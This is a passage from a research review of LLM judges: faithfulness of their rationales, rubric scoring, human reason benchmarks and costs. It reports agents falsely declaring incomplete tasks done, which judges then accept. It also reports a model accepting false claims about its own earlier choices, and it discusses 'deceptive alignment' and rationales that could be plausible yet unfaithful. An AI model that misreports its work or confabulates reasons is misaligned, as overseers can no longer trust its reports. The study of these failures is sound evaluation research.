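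Xu examined the token probabilities in 279 responses from GPT-OSS-120B, whose output format puts a reasoning field before the verdict. The verdict it gave always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 responses that took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the written reasoning had already determined the verdict, and that the verdict token only repeats it. This is an extreme case of the effect that Wang and colleagues found, in which a brief explanation narrows the spread of a judge's scores. The verdict's probability therefore shows no doubt, even when the evidence is balanced.

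The result shows that the judge's verdict is settled before the last token, but not how much earlier. The final token would be equally certain whether the judge reached its verdict by writing the reasoning or the verdict was set before the first word and shaped everything after it.

A further experiment tested whether changing the written material changes the verdict. Each of four judges first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list in view. The share of claims with conflicting evidence on which the judge took a side fell from 29% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 48% to 39% for GPT-OSS-120B. Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change. The lists influenced verdicts, but not always for the better. GPT-5.6 Terra also called one-sided evidence conflicting in 20% of cases, up from 9%.

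Many verdicts still went against evidence that the judge itself had listed. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 conflicting claims after making its list, and on 18 of them the list contained evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same was true of 23 out of 33 claims.

These are not necessarily mistakes. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contradicts it for healthy people but includes a caution about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges called the claim refuted, and many people would agree. When two reviewers relabelled 20 of the claims, they didn't agree that any of them was conflicting. A list of evidence shows what the judge had in view, but not how the judge weighed one item against another.

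### Removing parts of the input

Altering a judge's inputs can show what its verdict depends on, regardless of when the judge decided. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to judges that decide whether an agent operating a computer by clicking and typing has completed its task. The judge normally sees the last five screenshots, along with a text record of every action and the agent's stated reasoning at each step.

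| Change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the actions and the stated reasoning | 7.2 | 22.7% |
| Remove only the stated reasoning | 1.8 | 11.6% |
| Show different screenshots | under 0.5 | 5–7% |
| Change nothing and run the judge again | not given | 6–9% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others, because the judges' output is partly random. Showing different screenshots changed no more verdicts than running the judge again did, while removing all the text changed about three times as many. Repeated runs can differ even with the randomness turned down. Xu ran GPT-OSS-120B through two hosting services with the same prompt and settings meant to give the same output each time, and 22% of the verdicts differed. Researchers who edit a rationale need a similar control before they can attribute a changed verdict to the edit.

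Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and that this explains the judges' most common error. In about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts, the judge accepted an incomplete task as complete, often after the agent had declared it done.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears from the table. The screenshot tests changed which images the judge saw, or how many, but always left at least one. The main text test, however, removed the whole record, including the actions, which are evidence of what the agent did and not merely claims about it. Removing only the stated reasoning changed 11.6% of verdicts, not far above chance variation. A direct test would keep the actions and images and edit only the agent's closing claim of success.

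Input tests could also check a particular rationale. If a judge passes a run and gives the reason "the last screenshot shows the saved file", an evaluator can remove that screenshot and run the judge again. An unchanged verdict would cast doubt on the stated reason, unless the action log also records that the agent saved the file. When two parts of the input carry the same information, removing either one may not change the verdict, even if the judge relied on both.

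### Early commitment or text that settles the verdict

Some of these results suggest that models settle on an answer before they reason, and others suggest that the written reasoning determines the answer. Much of this conflict disappears because the tests measure different things. Removing the reasoning tests whether the model can reach its answer without it, while inserting contrary reasoning tests whether the text can change the answer. The same models gave both results on the anachronism questions, which is possible because a model can keep an early answer when its reasoning is removed and still change it when given an argument against it.

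Difficulty also matters, because models tend to have an answer in advance when the question is easy for them. The probes detected much less of this on logic questions. Judges probably follow the same pattern, since long reasoning improved their verdicts most on maths and coding problems.

The remaining differences are in the models and the text. Cox and colleagues worked mainly with small models that had not been trained to reason at length, and used questions with two possible answers. Hao and colleagues used models that had been trained to do so, gave them open-ended requests and supplied the decisive sentence themselves. The judges in *Opening LLM Judges* had no reasoning to follow, and Xu measured the verdict only after the reasoning was complete.

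A researcher could combine these methods by recording a judge's activations just before it writes its rationale, training a probe on them to predict the judge's own verdict, and then cutting or replacing the rationale on the same items. If the probe predicts a verdict and cutting the rationale doesn't change it, the judge did not need to write those reasons to reach that verdict. The reasons might still be right, because a model can work out in a single pass that an answer is wrong and then correctly explain why.

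## Whether judges' reasons match human reasons

A faithful rationale can still give bad reasons, even for a correct verdict. For example, a judge might prefer the better of two advertisements because it contains emojis, and say so in its rationale. The same judge may choose wrongly when the worse advertisement is the one with emojis. Researchers therefore also examine whether a judge's reasons are good, usually by comparing them with reasons people wrote.

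### Two measures of consistency

Verdict-rationale consistency is the share of rationales that support the verdict they accompany. To measure it, someone reads only the rationale and names the verdict it implies. The rationale "B is better because it gives the right date" supports a verdict for B even if the date is wrong, so this measure doesn't show whether the reason or the verdict is correct.

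Rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that a judge's own reasons recover. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure it with a procedure called MetaJudge. They split the human rationale into separate points and have the judge list its reasons before its verdict. Another language model then compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A reason that makes the same point with the same evidence gets 1, one that only touches on the point gets 0.25, and a vague or contrary one gets 0. Over *N* items,

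*rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ),*

where *Hₖ* is the number of human reasons for item *k*, and *Sₖ* is the highest total score from pairing them with the judge's reasons, using each reason at most once.

Because this matching is one-to-one, a vague reason can count only once. If people gave four reasons and the judge's complaint that "A ignores the instructions" half-matches three of them, *S* is 0.5 rather than 1.5, and the judge recovers 12.5% of the human reasons.

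The measure doesn't directly penalize false or trivial reasons, although they take up space in the list. In the tests, every judge had to give the same number of reasons, such as five. A judge that gave five reasons could recover at most 71% of the reasons for an item that had seven.

### Consistent rationales for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE*, the test set by Mikhailov and colleagues, contains human verdicts and rationales for 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. One person compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie on each criterion and explaining each choice. Twelve judges then assessed the same pairs. They were given the criteria in one call or in separate calls, and gave either verdicts alone or a short rationale before each verdict.

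The researchers scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies wins for A, wins for B and ties. This matters because people declared a tie in 95% of the safety comparisons. When the judges assessed all criteria in a single call and gave no reasons, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a macro-F1 of 49.4 out of 100. It gave the same verdict as the human rater 69% of the time, counting ties. Always giving the most common human verdict for each language and criterion would have matched 66% of the time, and no other judge exceeded that.

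The table shows how macro-F1 changed when the judges had to give reasons.

| Judges | All criteria in one call | A separate call for each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | +1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| The seven that almost always gave a usable verdict | 0.0 points | −2.0 points |

The average gain in the first row comes from three small models that often failed to return a verdict in a readable form. Asking for reasons raised their share of usable verdicts by 10.9 percentage points and their macro-F1 by 7.0 points. The other nine models must therefore have lost about half a point on average.

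In separate calls, reasons lowered macro-F1 most on truthfulness, by 4.6 points. The prompts asked for only one or two sentences, which is too little for checking facts.

To measure whether rationales matched their verdicts, Mikhailov and colleagues first used a program that estimates whether one text implies another. The program chose which of three statements each rationale most likely implied: A is better, B is better, or the two are equally good. It was unreliable in Yoruba, even on human rationales, so the researchers left that language out. In the other six languages, the program classified 66% of the rationales for wrong verdicts as supporting those verdicts.

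Two readers per language, all of them study authors, read judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the question or the answers. When a judge disagreed with the human label, the readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of 194 rationales and the human one from only 2%. For most of the rest, they couldn't tell which verdict the rationale supported.

The 2% is low partly by definition, because a rationale that supports a wrong verdict can't also support the right one. More informatively, readers recovered the judge's verdict from 85% of the rationales for correct verdicts, about the same share as for wrong verdicts, so a rationale that supports its verdict is no evidence that the verdict is right.

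The judges' rationales matched human reasoning more closely when their verdicts were correct. The researchers used the same program to estimate how much of the human reasoning followed from the judge's rationale, and the average was 36 to 39% for correct verdicts and 21 to 23% for wrong ones. Some gap is inevitable, because people who prefer different answers usually mention different strengths and faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales supported its own verdicts most often, while Claude Sonnet 4's covered the most human reasoning.

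### How many human reasons judges recover

The MetaJudge study began with HelpSteer3, a public collection in which experts compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, divided equally among code, science and technology, general conversation and multilingual tasks. They had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate criticisms, merge duplicates and discard vague remarks. Each pair in the final set had three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4.

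They then tested 19 models, and even the best recovered only about 0.4 of the human reasons. Models with similar verdict accuracy often differed greatly on this measure. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as the larger o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro, although their verdicts were about equally accurate.

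One example is a request for advertisements for "Tips" that convey that playing a game in advance relieves stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three short slogans, labeled in a heading as under 100 characters. The experts and both OpenAI models preferred B.

| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
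| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Share recovered | 75% | 0% |

o3-mini praised B's emojis, its clear labels and its heading about the character limit. It got no credit for mentioning the limit because it accepted B's heading as evidence instead of checking the length of the slogans. If B had carried the same heading above slogans that were too long, these reasons would still have favoured it.

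Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training, and nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini was doing that. The example also doesn't prove that emojis and labels produced the verdict, because o3-mini is trained to reason before it answers and may have detected the missing product name without listing it.

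The scores depended little on which model did the matching. Those from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model typically differed by 0.006. This shows the procedure is repeatable, though both models could make the same mistakes. The ranking of judges was also similar on a separate set of creative writing with reasons from other people (rank correlation of 0.85).

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

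Training on verdicts alone rewards a judge equally for checking the length of a slogan and for trusting its heading, as long as it picks the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore trained generative reward models with

*reward = verdict score × reason score.*

The verdict score is 1 if the judge's choice matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. The reason score is the average precision, which depends on how many human reasons the judge finds and how early it lists them. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human reason, the researchers calculate the share of matches among the judge's reasons up to and including that one. They add these shares and divide the total by the number of human reasons.

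Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons that match is 1/1 after the first and 2/3 after the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the matches came first and second, the score would be 0.50. In either case, the reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. The verdict score is necessary because a model trained only on the reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

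For each pair of answers, the model writes eight judgments, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The larger of the two trained models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, compared with 84.9% when trained on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, the scores were 82.0% and 75.7%.

The effect on the reasons was larger. The table gives rationale consistency before and after training.

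| Test set | Before training | Rewarded for verdicts | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, the source of the training data | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only verdicts taught the model to choose the preferred answer more often but made its reasons less like human ones. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero. However, the gain in rationale consistency barely carried over to creative writing, where it was 1.4 points on 207 items.

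Both judges then served as reward models for training a chatbot. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard, a test that compares chatbots' answers, the chatbot scored 69% when trained with the judge that learned from reasons and 62% when trained with the one that learned only from verdicts. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, with overlapping margins of error.

The JudgeBench result is the best evidence that learning human reasons improves the judge, because that benchmark doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But it doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, since a reward for resembling human explanations could also teach a model to write plausible reasons that have little to do with its verdict. The researchers did not remove or replace the listed reasons to see whether the verdict changed.

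### Scoring reasons without a human rationale

A good reason may be missing from the human list, and a reason that resembles a human one may rest on a false claim. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score rationales without comparing them with human ones. They treat each rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be sufficient to justify its verdict, and give it three scores:

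- Soundness measures whether the cited evidence supports the claims and whether each conclusion follows from them.
- Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the answers the rationale addresses. Another language model lists up to six of these before seeing any rationale.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The decision support score counts every criterion the rationale leaves out against the preferred answer. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale for A establishes that A is better than B on correctness and following instructions, but leaves out completeness and clarity. Even if B wins on both of those, A leads by 0.60 to 0.40, and the margin of 0.20 gives a score of (1 + 0.20) / 2, or 0.60. If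 the rationale establishes only that A is more correct, the worst-case margin is 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40, and the score is 0.30.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures (the cube root of their product), so a rationale that scores zero on any one of them gets zero overall.

For training, Sun and colleagues collected eight model-written judgments of each pair. A judgment with the right verdict always ranked above one with the wrong verdict. When all eight verdicts were right, training could still teach the model to prefer the best-supported rationale to the worst-supported one. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training examples were of this kind. Adding them to training on verdicts alone raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that a judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Part of this gain may come from having more examples.

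With the full method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 65.2% to 71.5%. It also kept the same preference in 81% of pairs when the answers were swapped, up from 68%, although the researchers had not trained it for this. On the HelpSteer3 pairs used by the MetaJudge study, the average precision of a trained judge's reasons rose from 0.21 to 0.26, even though the training used no human reasons.

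The researchers also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact, then checked whether the new rationale reflected the edit. A Llama judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after it. The share of rationales that repeated an outdated claim fell from 34% to 11%. After training, the rationales followed the evidence more closely, but the test doesn't establish that the verdicts depend on the rationales. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show faithfulness.

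The method still relies on human verdicts to determine which choice is right, and on language models to write the criteria and list the important differences. If those models overlook the same fault as the judge, the judge's rationale can receive full marks for coverage.

### Human reasons as a standard

Human reasons are an imperfect standard because people don't always give good ones. In the advertising example, the experts read "count limit 100" as a limit on characters, which three of A's four slogans exceed. But the request doesn't specify characters, and the four slogans total about 65 words, so A would meet a 100-word limit. A judge that took the limit to mean words would miss one of the four human reasons, though its reading would be defensible.

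One *PRIMEAPE* comparison concerns the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The human rater preferred A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because it focused on what set the tool apart from its competitors, while A included benefits common to most online software. Gemini's reason fits the meaning of "unique selling point" better, but its verdict counts as wrong because it differs from the human label.

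People are also often mistaken about why they chose something. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position as a reason. GPT-4 similarly favoured whichever answer came first while praising its content.

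Wu tested this kind of error on a task much like the one human raters do. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. In four cases per person, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected answer and claimed that the person had selected it. People objected in only 18 of 200 cases. The 200 explanations divided as follows:

| Explanation | Share |
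|---|---|
| Pointed out the switch | 9% |
| Cited something from the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Cited something from the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Too general to fit either answer in particular | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

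These figures probably overstate how easily raters lose track of their choices in normal work. The explanation page showed only one answer, while *PRIMEAPE* raters could see both as they wrote. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switch afterwards, so some people noticed the switch without objecting. Language models also sorted the explanations first, although a person checked their classifications. Still, the 21% shows that people can write specific reasons for a choice they didn't make.

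Some models do this too. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. But when DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, it accepted 52% of the false claims, up from 1.5%.

A human reason can still be a useful standard even if it isn't what led the rater to choose. "A never names the product" is true and relevant even if the rater chose B for its layout. The comparison works as long as the human list contains true points that a careful judge should notice. Reasons that someone can check against the answers are therefore a better standard than general impressions, and the MetaJudge procedure favours them by discarding vague remarks. But it also discards praise, so a judge gets no credit for recognizing a strength that the experts valued.

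People also disagree, but much of their disagreement was removed when the data were prepared. For the creative writing set, Wang and colleagues had three people assess each of 350 pairs and kept the 207 on which they agreed. For HelpSteer3, GPT-5 merged comments from several experts and dropped conflicting statements, so a judge has to match a combined list of reasons that may not be the list any single expert wrote. To know how poor a score of 0.4 is, a researcher would need to measure how many of these reasons another expert would find independently.

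Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one label per criterion for each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, so nobody can measure how often raters would have disagreed. Raters marked ties on naturalness in 95% of French comparisons and 3% of Hindi ones, perhaps partly because different raters used the option differently. On 9% of comparisons, the five best judges all agreed with each other but not with the human rater. In more than half of these, the judges chose a winner where the rater saw a tie. The judges may share a bias, or the rater may have missed a real difference. A second human label would help show which is more likely.

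Collecting more human reasons brings back some of the cost that model judges were meant to save. In *PRIMEAPE*, all 396,900 judge calls cost an estimated $660, while the human verdicts and reasons cost about $11,000 in wages. At the same $5 per comparison, 200 usable pairs would cost about $5,100 if three people assessed each pair and disagreements were discarded at the rate seen in the creative writing set. HelpSteer3 contains 40,476 pairs, so even one set of human reasons for each would cost about $200,000.

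Wang and colleagues argue that collecting reasons adds little work when experts already have to write them, and that asking for reasons encourages raters to assess answers more carefully. They acknowledge that the need for high-quality human reasons limits how far their method can scale. The cost of collecting reasons is easier to justify for training a judge, because the trained judge can grade any number of answers and researchers can reuse a public collection such as HelpSteer3 for free. A team with a specialized task would usually still have to pay for its own collection.

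## Procedures that make the verdict depend on the reasons

A judge can list every reason an expert would give and still choose its verdict on other grounds. An evaluation can prevent this by having the judge record its findings on a list of criteria and then calculating the grade from those findings with a fixed formula. The record then accurately shows how the grade was calculated, because the formula uses nothing else, but it does not explain how the judge arrived at each finding.

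### Adding up a rubric

*PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, uses a simple formula:

*score = points won / points available.*

Some rubrics also subtract points for faults. A rubric for the "Tips" advertisements from the MetaJudge study might look like this, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the product | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions playing the game in advance | 4 | 4 | 0 |
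| Keeps every slogan under 100 characters | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses hashtags | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total out of 9 | | 3 | 5 |

B wins by 56% to 33%. Anyone who disagrees can point to a particular mark or weight. For instance, if mentioning advance play earned seven points, A would win by 6 to 5. A label naming the author could change the result only by changing one of the marks. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of automatic grading of legal answers, that language models make mistakes in sums, so a program should do the addition.

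The table doesn't show why B got two points for length. One judge might count the characters while another trusts B's heading, as o3-mini did, and both would record the same mark. A judge who likes B overall could also give it higher marks on several criteria.

Requiring a quotation with each mark helps a little, since a program can check that the quoted words occur in the answer. But Nagl notes that a quotation doesn't show that the passage meets the criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a further step, in which a second model checks whether the explanation for each item supports its mark. This tests verdict-rationale consistency for individual items, so it can't show what produced the mark either.

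### When the overall verdict departs from the criteria

Many judges score several criteria and then give an overall verdict of their own, with no formula connecting the two. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well the criterion scores predict that verdict. Four judges compared models' answers to the 500 questions of Arena-Hard Auto with those of a baseline model. They rated each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, always on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted the equation

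*overall score = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style + error,*

choosing the weights *b* that best predicted the judge's overall scores. They then calculated

*R² = 1 − variance of the errors / variance of the overall scores.*

An *R²* of 1 means the criterion scores predict the overall score perfectly, and 0 means they don't help at all. The researchers also tried an equation with squares and products of the criterion scores, and used whichever equation fitted better. The table shows the share of variance left unexplained.

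| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the prompt told the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task. Suppose half the tasks are maths questions, which a judge scores only on correctness, and half are stories, which it scores only on style. Its verdicts follow its own criterion scores perfectly. Yet if the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, a single set of weights for all the tasks explains only half the variance in the verdicts.

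Missing scores may also have distorted the results. When the researchers' program could not find a score in the output, it recorded no preference. This happened for 8 to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores, depending on the set-up, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

The study also found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. This suggests a halo effect, in which people judge all five criteria from one general impression. But the correlations could also reflect real differences in quality, because the models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that is much better than another is likely to be better on most criteria.

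*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) offers a fairer test, in which twelve model judges and two human raters scored student essays on the same traits. On its measure of halo, where a higher number means more halo, the median judge scored 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher score.

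Some evaluators try to prevent halo by judging each criterion in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. The results are mixed. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed a lot but the models' ranking stayed much the same. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues found that separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points when the judges also had to write rationales.

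### Locking the evidence before scoring

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested whether a stricter procedure protects judges from false labels. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries of a document, with nearly the same content. The labels, however, attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarizing program. The study compared three procedures:

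- Direct verdict: the judge picks the better summary or declares a tie, and explains briefly.
- Criteria first: the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decides.
- Locked evidence: the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and bases its verdict on the scores.

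Each judge gave a verdict with the labels reversed and then saw the correct labels. The table shows how often it changed its verdict.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Much of the stability in the last column comes from ties. When the judges saw no labels, they called 82 to 94% of pairs ties under the locked-evidence procedure and 71 to 84% under the criteria-first procedure, but none when they gave direct verdicts. Most of these ties were probably right, since two people who checked 100 pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties.

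Verdicts that took a side may have been no more stable than before. With inverted labels and locked evidence, Llama-3.1-8B took a side on 83 of 1,000 pairs, and about 50 verdicts later changed. If all those changes were among the 83 pairs, it changed 60% of its choices. Gemma-2-9B took a side on only 77 pairs but changed about 220 verdicts, so at least 143 ties must have become choices. Some stability may also be automatic, because a judge that scores the corrected pair from its old notes has little basis for changing its verdict.

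The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone. Padding raised the share of verdicts for the altered summary by 4 to 11 percentage points with direct verdicts, 9 to 14 points with criteria first, and at most 2 points with locked evidence. The results for tone were almost the same. Listing criteria without locking the evidence made the judges more sensitive to both changes than giving a direct verdict did, perhaps because a confident tone can pass for fluency.

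The criteria-first prompt printed in the paper requires only a verdict and a short explanation, with no scores for the criteria. The judge could therefore read the criteria and reach a verdict without applying them. Only the locked procedure made the judge base its verdict on recorded findings, although the judge still did the addition itself.

These results cover only summaries and small, older models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't show whether locked evidence makes a judge too reluctant to choose. A judge that called every pair a tie would never be swayed by false labels, but it would be useless as an evaluator. The judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to an older program's, but the paper doesn't report this separately for each procedure.

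### The puzzle of the inverted labels

One result doesn't fit the idea that the judges simply followed labels. Without labels, the direct judges chose the language model's summary about half the time. With correct labels, they chose it in 75 to 100% of pairs. Inverting the labels should have made them choose the older program's summary, but according to the paper's counts, they still chose the language model's in 75 to 100% of pairs.

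Position can't easily explain this, because the researchers randomized the order of the summaries. The mere presence of a label may have had some effect, since meaningless labels moved four of the five judges towards the same summary, though they moved the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, the other way.

The paper may also contain an error. In a different table, inverted labels moved direct verdicts 21 to 25 points towards the other summary, which is the one those labels favour under the paper's formulas. If that table is right, the judges did follow the inverted labels, at least in part.

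The counts also make it unclear why verdicts changed after the correction. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose the same summary in all 1,000 pairs whether the labels were correct or inverted. If only the labels mattered, correcting them should have changed nothing, yet these judges changed 76% and 82% of their direct verdicts. They may have been reacting to being told they had made a mistake. To test this, researchers could announce a correction but show the same labels again. If verdicts still changed, the high rates would reflect how readily judges back down as well as how much they rely on labels.

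### Rubrics compared with overall judgments

A rubric can improve a judge's grades by specifying what a good answer contains, even if the judge doesn't score each element separately. Nagl describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 answers from four American law school exams. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Making it score each element of the rubric separately brought no further improvement, though separate scores may still be worthwhile because people can check them.

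The benefit also depends on the model. On German law exams, giving GPT-5 a grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders, but giving GPT-5.1 the scheme and a sample solution lowered its agreement.

When a grade is a sum of points, an answer can score well despite an error that should fail it. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, a language model with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a professional exam gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends that rubrics define such errors in advance, though nobody tested whether this would have corrected the language model's grades.

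The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers scored the answers with expert-written rubrics on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better answer came out ahead (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
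| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per assessment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rubrics separated the answers poorly, partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. All eight model judges that the researchers tested also recovered the intended order better with pairwise choices.

However, the better answers were usually longer, and the lawyers may have favoured length. The researchers collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the pairwise result from 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the rubric result. This correction would be too large if the longer answers were better because they covered more, as thorough legal memos often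 do.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also attributes much of the noise in benchmarks to scoring answers one at a time on a rubric, rather than to model judges themselves. It measured random variation of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement reported in published work was only 0.28. Pairwise choices may therefore be better for ranking similar systems, but they do not record which requirements an answer failed to meet.

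### Who writes the rubric and how often graders agree

Experts still write better rubrics than models do, according to the studies in Nagl's review. Having a model improve an existing rubric is also risky. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people, which can happen when the clearer text leads all the judges to the same wrong reading.

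A more detailed prompt can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that when judges marked answers as right or wrong, detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy.

Studies of individual rubric items often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

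*κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).*

In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.59 between experts. In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B gave the same mark as legal experts on 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports higher agreement, 89% with a kappa of 0.76, but two of the paper's authors supplied the human marks.

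The marking scale makes a large difference to how well judges agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of models that write research reports, found that agreement fell by about 20 points of macro-F1 when judges could use a middle mark between yes and no. But yes-or-no marks don't distinguish a nearly complete answer from a hopeless one.

On many criteria, a model does about as well as another human rater. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one of several human raters of student answers with a model, and on 91 of 103 criteria, agreement within the group did not fall. The paper still recommends human review.

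Errors on single items bias the total if they mostly go in one direction. On a rubric with ten one-point items, a judge that agrees with an expert on 80% of items and errs only by being too strict gives a total two points below the expert's on average. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found this kind of error in three model judges. The judges agreed with experts on 89 to 98% of the items the experts marked as unmet, but were stricter than the experts about what counted as meeting a criterion.

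Running the judge again would probably correct few of these errors. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), repeated verdicts on the same item agreed about 95% of the time. That is well above the agreement between judges and people in the studies of individual items, which suggests that judges mostly repeat their errors.

### What the procedures cost

The extra model calls cost far less than the $5 that a human comparison cost in *PRIMEAPE*. At the illustrative token prices used earlier, reading a pair of answers costs 0.6 cents, so grading 20 criteria in separate calls costs about 12 cents plus the cost of output. Locked evidence might cost about two cents if the notes run to 400 tokens.

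Writing the rubrics takes much more expert time. According to Nagl, each *PLawBench* item took about three expert hours, including its rubric. An expert working at the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could grade about 38 answers by hand in that time, so a rubric that takes this long saves time only if the judge grades more than about 38 answers to the same question.

A benchmark that puts the same questions to hundreds of systems easily passes that number, and so does a large exam. Everyday chatbot conversations don't, because users keep asking new questions, so an evaluator of those conversations has to rely on general criteria or on rubrics that a model writes for each question.

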